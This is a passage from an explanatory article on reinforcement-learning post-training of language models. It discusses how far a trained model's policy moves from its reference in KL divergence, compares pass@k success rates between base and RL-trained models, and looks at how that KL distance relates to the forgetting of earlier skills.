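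Forcing this opening raised the untrained model's accuracy on 500 maths problems from 42% to 78%, while the RL-trained version got 75%. The opening had a probability of 0.14, so always using it takes about 2 nats of KL. Going from 42% to 78% needs at least 0.27 nats, and more if some problems are much harder than others, so the forced opening may use up to seven times the necessary KL. The excess comes mostly from a choice of words that few readers would mind.

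*Sparse but Critical* (2026) also found that the changes were concentrated in a few token positions. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with DAPO, over 83% of positions showed almost no change, even without a KL penalty. Under SimpleRL, another training method, the share was over 98%. The paper measured change with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded relative of KL.

Despite both results, the KL of a whole response could still be large. With the cue, Olmo's responses averaged 6,700 tokens, so even 0.001 nats per token would add up to 6.7 nats. That is more than the frontier requires for perfect success on a problem the reference policy solves once in 500 tries.

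### Comparing success over many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. For the reference policy, this is also the success rate of best-of-k with a perfect checker. According to *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), models without RL training already produce correct answers given 128 or 1,024 attempts. Best-of-n with that many attempts has a KL of at most 3.9 or 5.9 nats, respectively. It isn't a practical alternative to the trained model, because it needs the answer key for every new problem.

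Pass@k can show that a trained model is off the frontier without any KL measurement. The tilted optimum raises the success rate on every problem that the reference policy sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so its pass@k is never lower than the reference policy's. If the trained model's pass@k is lower than the reference policy's by more than sampling noise, its success rate has fallen on some problems and it can't be the tilted optimum for any beta.

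*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) found that, for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, RL raised single-attempt accuracy but not pass@k at large k. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. The model began to solve some problems it had failed in all 256 attempts, but as training continued, it stopped solving more. Some of these changes are due to chance. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail 256 times in a row 77% of the time, and may solve it in the next 256 without any training. But chance doesn't explain why training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on difficult benchmarks.

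The pattern can also be reversed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that use tools. On one category of tasks, the RL-trained model succeeded 33.5% of the time in a single attempt, against 36.3% for the base model, but was 4 points ahead at 64 attempts. Judged only by single-attempt reward, this policy would look worse than the base model.

Some training deliberately aims for success over several attempts. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that, if the objective is pass@k minus a KL penalty, the best policy is still a tilted version of the reference policy, but with a different effective beta for each problem. Differentiating the objective gives

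effective beta = β / ( k·(1−s)^(k−1) )

where s is the optimum's success rate on that problem. For k = 8, the effective beta is 0.18β at a success rate of 5% and 16β at 50%. Such a policy uses its KL on hard problems and leaves easier ones almost alone. Even after perfect training, it would usually fall below the single-attempt frontier, which requires the same beta for every problem.

### What extra KL means when staying close wasn't the aim

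When the training objective doesn't penalize KL, the best reason to care about it is that it may predict side effects. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that models forget more of their earlier skills the further training moves them from the original model, as measured by KL on the new task. It also found that RL tends towards the solutions closest to the original model, whereas supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away. A reasoning model with a large gap may therefore have forgotten more than it needed to, even though its training objective didn't measure forgetting.

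The link between KL and forgetting is loose, however. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), GRPO also had a smaller KL and forgot less than supervised fine-tuning, but the correlation across all models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, so KL accounted for about a quarter of the variation in forgetting. That study measured KL from the original model to the trained one, the opposite direction from the reward–KL graph. Its measure heavily penalizes a trained model for dropping responses the original would give, while the graph's mainly penalizes it for favouring responses the original rarely gives. A team worried about forgetting would learn more by retesting the old skills than by measuring the gap.
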